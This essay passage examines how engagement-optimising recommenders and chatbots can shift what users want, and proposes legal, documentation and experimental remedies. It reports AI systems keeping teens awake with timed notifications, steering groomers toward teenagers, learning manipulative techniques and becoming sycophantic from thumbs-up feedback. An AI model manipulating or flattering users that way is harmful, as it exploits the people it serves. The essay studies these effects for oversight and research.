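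In a negligence case, lack of intent is not a defence. The jury would ask whether a reasonably careful company would have foreseen the risk and checked for it, and a company with internal slides on late-night use would have trouble arguing that the risk was unforeseeable. But each teenager would have to show that the notifications were a substantial factor in causing an injury. The logs could help show this because they record when each notification arrived and what happened next.

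New Mexico's nuisance statute applies only to someone who acts "knowingly", though the older common-law version doesn't require knowledge. Meta's internal tests in 2019 found that 26% of the accounts Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who seek to exploit children, belonged to teenagers. Presumably nobody chose this result, which a recommender that predicts engagement can produce by matching people to what they look at. Once a company has run such a test, it knows about the problem, so a rule based on knowledge gives companies a reason not to test.

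The AI Act covers systems that have either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour. The Commission's 2025 guidelines accept that a system can learn manipulative techniques its provider never intended, for example through training on human feedback. But true messages sent at a bad moment might not count as a manipulative technique. The ban on exploiting age-related vulnerability seems more likely to apply here, provided that months of lost sleep count as significant harm. It would probably not apply if the user were a sad 40-year-old.

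The Digital Services Act fits this case best because it requires large platforms to look for such effects before anyone has proved an injury. The regulator would ask whether the company had checked for harm among users who sleep badly, rather than whether anyone had meant to keep them awake. It would still need to find out whether the company had looked only at averages across all users.

Meta's settlement avoids most of these questions by blocking notifications to minors after 10 p.m. by default, whatever the policy has learned. This is the easiest of these rules to enforce but also the easiest to work around, since a policy that can no longer send messages at 1 a.m. may learn that 9:55 p.m. works nearly as well.

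## What research across disciplines would need

Machine-learning researchers choose the reward in their experiments but mostly run them on simulated people. Psychologists, economists and political scientists observe real people but rarely know which reward shaped the feed or chatbot those people use. For example, the experiments in which people deactivated Facebook couldn't show how a different reward would have affected them. Companies know the reward and can observe their users, but the tests they publish mostly measure engagement.

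*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) called for an interdisciplinary field, "Preference Science", to study how AI systems change what people want. *Barriers for Academic Data Science Research* (Greene, Martens and Shmueli, 2022) examined why academics can hardly study how platforms modify behaviour. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) proposed that developers keep a public record of what each system optimises, which goes further than Whittlestone and colleagues' suggestion that companies say where they use reinforcement learning.

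### Agreeing on what a preference is

Suppose a woman plans to stop watching videos at eleven, watches until two, and says the next morning that she wishes she hadn't. Economists often infer preferences from choices, which would mean she preferred the videos to sleep. A survey would record the opposite. A psychologist might instead ask how much she liked each video. Recommenders mostly rely on choices, and Franklin and colleagues note that companies have largely dropped user ratings because ratings predict behaviour less well than choices do.

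More data on her viewing wouldn't settle the question. Franklin and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that behaviour alone can't reveal both what people want and how rationally they pursue it. The woman may be watching the videos because she wants to, or she may want to sleep and be failing to. Both explanations fit the same viewing log, so a researcher has to assume something about what she wants or how rationally she acts.

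Franklin and colleagues define a preference as any mental process, conscious or automatic, that makes someone like or dislike something. This definition covers habits and emotions as well as considered goals, which lets the disciplines pool their findings but makes the word less precise. If an urge to check the phone and a settled wish to quit are both preferences, a claim that an app changed a user's preferences could refer to either, so researchers would have to specify which one they measured.

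Their distinction between *meta-preferences* and *preference-change preferences* is more useful for judging harm. A meta-preference is about what one's preferences should be, such as a wish to care less about likes, while a preference-change preference is about how preferences form. The jazz listener might welcome a new taste that came from hearing good albums, but object to one produced by notifications timed to her low moods. Philosophers have worked on such distinctions for decades. The obstacle is turning them into survey questions that people understand and answer consistently.

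### Reward Reports

Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, provide a template for the record they want developers to keep. It has six parts, shown here with entries for an invented video app:

| Part | What it records | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system and when this reward was in use | The ranking team, since 1 March |
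| Optimisation intent | The goal, the horizon, what counts as reward, what the company monitors without rewarding it, and known failures | Reward minutes watched over 30 days; monitor how many people want to use the app less |
| Institutional interface | Whom the system affects and how they can object | Viewers, video makers and parents; an appeals form |
| Implementation | How the company measures and combines rewards, which algorithm it uses and how often it retrains | Discount factor of 0.95 per session; daily retraining |
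| Evaluation | Tests before and after release, and how far to trust them | A seven-day A/B test, too short to detect habits |
| Maintenance | The date of the next review, events that trigger an earlier one, and a log of changes | Review each quarter, or sooner if night-time use rises by 5% |

The log of changes is the main difference from earlier documentation, which describes a model or dataset at one moment. Gilbert and colleagues expect a system's effects to emerge after release, as users respond and engineers retrain it, so each new version of the report has to include a review of the last version's assumptions. For GPT-4o, such a log would have recorded the addition of thumbs-up ratings to the reward, and the section on monitoring would have shown that no release test covered sycophancy.

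The template also includes measures that engineers use to tune a system but leave out of its reward. This would cover the case of Pinterest, where a supervised ranker gained a longer time horizon because analysts kept choosing changes that brought people back. Gilbert and colleagues call this kind of process "human-driven RL" in their earlier white paper.

No company seems to have adopted Reward Reports as a routine practice, and the project's website lists none that has taken up the idea. The researchers wrote the published examples themselves, though Meta's developers helped with the one closest to a consumer product. It covers BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and planned to improve using public feedback. The others cover a film recommender called MovieLens, a game-playing program and a traffic simulation. Lambert explains in *Deep RL Course* that the most influential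 systems belong to private companies with little regulation, so "the burden of documentation falls on the public".

OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update and Meta's paper on its character chatbots contain much of what a Reward Report would, but both companies chose what to disclose and when. Companies have reasons to keep rewards secret, since rivals could copy them and spammers could exploit them. Companies may also not fully understand their own systems. Greene and colleagues quote YouTube data scientists as saying that their system contains many learning agents they do not control.

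A law could require some of this disclosure. The largest platforms in the EU already have to publish yearly risk assessments and outside audits. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe these documents as "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand" and built a search tool for them. A regulator could require the same documents to include the reward, the horizon and the log of changes. Even full disclosure would show only what the company tried to optimise, and researchers would still have to find out what happened to users.

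### Considered preferences and long follow-up

Economists can measure unwanted use by offering people time limits, but they cannot offer a similar limit on becoming angrier. To study changes in tastes and politics, researchers need surveys that ask people at the outset which changes they would welcome, and later whether they endorse the changes that occurred.

The usual ideal is what a person would want with full information, time to think and no pressure. Franklin and colleagues object that this ideal depends on a meta-preference, because some people feel that their true preferences appear in emotional moments. A study could therefore ask people which of their own judgements they trust most, instead of assuming they trust the calm ones.

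Epidemiologists know how to follow the same people for years, but researchers studying platforms can lose access to data before their study ends. In 2018, one of Greene's co-authors collected Facebook "likes", with consent, from more than 6,500 people in Flanders and combined them with survey answers about politics. When reviewers asked for further work, the team couldn't repeat the study because Facebook had cut off that kind of access. Twitter ended its free academic data service in 2023, and Meta closed its research tool CrowdTangle a year later. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, asks who will now be able to check whether measures such as Meta's new limits for teenagers work.

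### Checking simulated users against real ones

Simulated users would be more useful if researchers knew when to trust them. Economists sometimes test a model of behaviour by fitting it to one group in an experiment and using it to predict what the other group did. Researchers could test a model of feed users the same way, by fitting it to people with a myopic feed, predicting how a long-horizon feed would change similar people, and comparing the prediction with what happened in a group that used one.

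Predicting ordinary clicks is too easy a test for a model of users, because a long-horizon policy may lead people into situations that rarely occur in the logs, where the model has little data to learn from. In Carroll and colleagues' experiment on preference shifts, a learned model made the riskiest recommender look much safer than it was. Outsiders can't run the experiments needed for a better test. Greene and colleagues add that a simulation or mock platform can't fully reproduce the scale of a real platform, or the way its users influence each other.

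### Access to data under Article 40

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to give data to researchers who study systemic risks in the EU. Researchers apply directly to the company for public data, such as posts. A national regulator must vet researchers before they can get any other data, such as records of what the recommender showed to whom.

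*Vetted Researcher Data Access*, from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, sets out seven conditions for vetting. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and keep the data secure. They must also show that they need the data they ask for, study systemic risks or measures against them, and publish the results free of charge. The regulator decides most cases because most large platforms have their EU base in Ireland. If it approves an application, it sends the platform a formal request. According to the law firm Matheson, the platform can then ask for changes, and mediation may follow before the researchers receive any data.

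Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe their team's early attempt to get TikTok data on how paid influencers and live streams had promoted candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. The team applied through the Dutch regulator on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened, and was rejected on 19 February 2026 for failing five of the seven conditions. The Dutch regulator's opinion wasn't binding, and the decision fell under Irish law. The researchers couldn't prove that they worked at universities because their documents weren't in an official language of the authority making the decision.

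Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for some of this and accept that such sensitive data needs strict protection. They conclude that an application is a legal procedure that needs a university's lawyers and security staff from the start. They also warn that if researchers can't share the data, others will find it hard to check the results.

*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a summary of a keynote by the researcher Katrin Weller, reports that regulators had not approved any application for non-public data by mid-September 2026. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) describes a meeting in May to prepare platforms for the first requests. Public data has been easier to get, but access has varied by platform. Snurblog reports that, in a tracker based on researchers' own accounts, X had rejected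 about three quarters of applications and TikTok had approved about three quarters. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) examines how that decision affects researchers.

The companies' own A/B tests may be the most valuable non-public data for studying influence incentives. Bruns reports that researchers asked for such data when the EU was drawing up the access rules. If a platform has already compared a longer horizon with a shorter one on millions of people, outsiders could look for effects on the heaviest users that were not visible in the company's averages. But applicants must specify data they have never seen, and old tests seldom include surveys of what people wanted.

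Article 40 may also apply to chat assistants. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, notes that the Commission added ChatGPT to its list as a search engine in August 2026. No one has yet tested whether researchers could use the article to obtain records of how OpenAI uses thumbs-up ratings. The article gives researchers access to data but no right to change anyone's feed, so they can't run a new experiment under it alone.

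### Experiments without the platform's help

A browser extension, like the one Piccardi and colleagues used on X, rearranges the feed on the user's own computer. The researchers choose the change, the participants install the extension knowingly, and the company doesn't have to agree.

A platform can object to research even when the users taking part have consented. Researchers at New York University recruited about 6,500 volunteers to record the political advertisements Facebook showed them, and Greene and colleagues report that Facebook stopped the project. Brookings' *6 principles for independent research in a digital world* warns that the cost of a threatened lawsuit can deter legal research.

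An extension also can't change the reward of the platform's own system. Researchers could partly work around this by having the extension collect a few hundred posts and letting their own policy choose which to show first. They could then compare a long-horizon policy with a myopic one, but they would train both on a few thousand people, whereas platforms train on millions. The platform's recommender would also keep learning from how people responded to the rearranged feed. Extensions also miss most use of phone apps.

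Open platforms give researchers more control. On Bluesky, outsiders can build feeds that people use inside the ordinary service. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) argues that this lets independent researchers change the recommender on a live network. They would know the reward and observe real people, a combination that is otherwise missing. But Bluesky's users may differ from TikTok's or Instagram's, and they can switch to another feed at any time. An effect on Bluesky would show that a long-horizon policy can change people, but a null result would be only weak evidence that a company with far more data could not do so.

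### A comparison of three feeds

The most direct test would need a large platform's cooperation. In a year-long study on a video app, for example, researchers could randomly assign consenting adults to one of three feeds. Two would rank videos with the same neural network, inputs and reward, minutes watched. The long-horizon feed would count minutes over the following month, and the myopic feed only those from the next video. The third feed would be chronological.

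The main comparison is between the two ranked feeds, because they differ only in their horizons. Comparing them with the chronological feed gives a rougher idea of what personalised ranking does as a whole.

Participants would answer surveys before the study and after one, three, six and twelve months. Each month they would also say how many hours they want to spend on the app. The main outcome would be how far their actual use exceeds that target. Researchers would also keep each person's first target, since a feed might change how much people plan to watch. The surveys would also cover sleep, well-being, feelings about political opponents and whether people are glad of their new interests.

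At the end, everyone would see the same 50 videos, chosen in advance, and say which they would like to watch. In the sleep-reminder study, it was unclear whether the users or the recommender had changed. Here, because everyone would choose from the same videos, any difference between the groups' choices would come from the users.

The number of participants depends mainly on the smallest difference the study should detect. For two groups of equal size, each needs about

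n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 16 / d²

people, where d is the difference in standard deviations. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. If 30% of people drop out, researchers have to recruit n / 0.7.

| Difference to detect | People needed per group | Recruits per group with 30% dropout | Recruits for three groups |
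|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 400 | 570 | 1,700 |
| 0.10 | 1,600 | 2,300 | 6,900 |
| 0.05 | 6,400 | 9,100 | 27,400 |
| 0.02 | 40,000 | 57,100 | 171,400 |

A difference of 0.05 is about the gain in well-being among people who stayed off Facebook or Instagram for five extra weeks. Switching between two ranked versions of one app probably affects well-being less than leaving the app, so even 27,400 recruits might be too few to detect an effect. The effect on unwanted use could be larger, which is a reason to make unwanted use the main outcome.

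Researchers can reduce the number of participants they need by measuring the outcome before the study and adjusting for it. If people's scores before and after have a correlation of 0.7, the number needed falls by about half, from 6,400 to 3,300 per group. Identifying vulnerable users in advance helps more. If the whole average effect of 0.05 comes from a tenth of users, each of whom changes by 0.5, a study that recruits only those users needs about 64 per group.

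Recruiting more people makes up for the numbers lost to dropout, but does not correct the bias that dropout can cause. If the people most harmed by the long-horizon feed delete the app and stop answering surveys, those who remain will look healthier than the whole group was. The study would therefore have to keep surveying people after they delete the app.

### When users affect each other

The calculation assumes that one person's feed doesn't affect anyone else, which is unlikely on a social platform. Someone with the long-horizon feed may send a video to a friend with the chronological one, who then experiences some of the long-horizon feed's effect. If a fifth of the effect spreads to the other groups, a true difference of 0.05 would be measured as 0.04, and the study would need 10,000 people per group instead of 6,400.

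Assigning whole communities to the same feed reduces this problem. Economists have long done something similar with villages, though online communities overlap more than villages do. Because people in a community resemble each other, each additional member adds less information, and the sample has to grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people per community and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between communities. With 100 people per community and ρ = 0.01, the number needed almost doubles, to about 12,700 per group.

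Other algorithms on the platform can also interfere with an experiment. Greene and colleagues discuss a dating-site experiment in which users who could browse profiles anonymously got fewer matches, because the people they viewed no longer knew of their interest. If the site's recommender had used those hidden visits to suggest the anonymous users as matches, it could have partly cancelled this effect. Greene and colleagues therefore want researchers to know a system's inputs, rewards and possible actions before they interpret an experiment on it.

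In the study of three feeds, the two ranked feeds would also need separate models, each trained only on data from its own users. Otherwise the myopic feed's model could learn from people the long-horizon feed had already changed. But 9,100 people may provide too little data to train a good policy. The company could instead run each policy on a million users and survey only the 9,100 who had joined the study. That would provide enough data, but it would mean experimenting on nearly two million people who had not agreed to take part.

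### Whether such an experiment is ethical

Companies already make comparisons like this routinely. Greene and colleagues point out that American rules on research with human subjects cover changes to a person's surroundings for research purposes, which would describe most A/B tests. University researchers need approval from an ethics board, but Gilbert and colleagues write that technology companies are not held to established standards for the experiments that reinforcement learning involves. Someone could argue that rejecting the study would protect nobody, because people would get the same feeds anyway and no one outside the company would learn what effects they had.

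That argument works only if the study exposes people to nothing new, so it doesn't justify giving someone a feed that the researchers expect to make them lose sleep. Medical researchers usually require *equipoise*, real uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better. A trial of long horizons would probably meet this standard, since no published experiment has measured whether they do real users more good or harm.

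Researchers could lower the risk by recruiting people who already use a long-horizon feed and moving some of them to the other two feeds. Participants would then face no added risk, except perhaps from flaws in the new feed. But Gauthier and colleagues found that turning X's algorithm on changed political views while turning it off did not, so a study that only removes a feed could miss the effects of starting to use it. New users would give the clearest evidence, but the ethical objection is strongest for them.

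Consent raises a similar conflict. If researchers tell people that the study tests whether a feed causes compulsive use, some will monitor their own use more closely. Researchers could reasonably tell participants that the study compares three ways of choosing videos, that some may increase use, and that participants won't learn which ranked feed they have until the end. The standard example of what to avoid is a large experiment in which Facebook and academic researchers changed people's feeds to test whether emotions spread between users. Many people objected when they learned of it because nobody had asked the participants for consent.

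Participants must also be free to leave their assigned feed. The EDPB, the joint body of Europe's data-protection authorities, advises platforms in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) to present a feed without profiling on equal terms with the profiled one, respect the user's choice and stop profiling while the non-profiled feed is on. In the EU, the researchers could therefore not hold anyone in a profiled feed, and they would need separate consent to collect data from people in the chronological group. They should also analyse people by the feed they were first given, because those who switch are likely to differ from those who stay.

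An independent board could review the results monthly and stop the study if, say, sleep or depression worsened sharply in one group. It should look at the worst-affected users as well as the averages. Excluding people with depression would make the study safer but leave out some of those most at risk. Excluding minors is easier to defend, but most of the lawsuits concern minors, and results from adults may not apply to them. Ethics boards may struggle with these choices because many, according to Greene and colleagues, have experience mainly of medical and traditional behavioural research.

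The company would still control the feeds, so the researchers' independence would depend on the contract. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) warns that research by the industry often reaches conclusions that suit it. Medicine has partial remedies, including public registration of the main outcome before a trial begins and a right to publish whatever the result. A platform company can also change its system during a study, and when Facebook changed its ranking during the 2020 election experiments, it altered what the comparison meant. The contract should therefore also require the company to log every change to the reward or the ranking during the study, as a Reward Report would, and to give researchers that log before they analyse the results.
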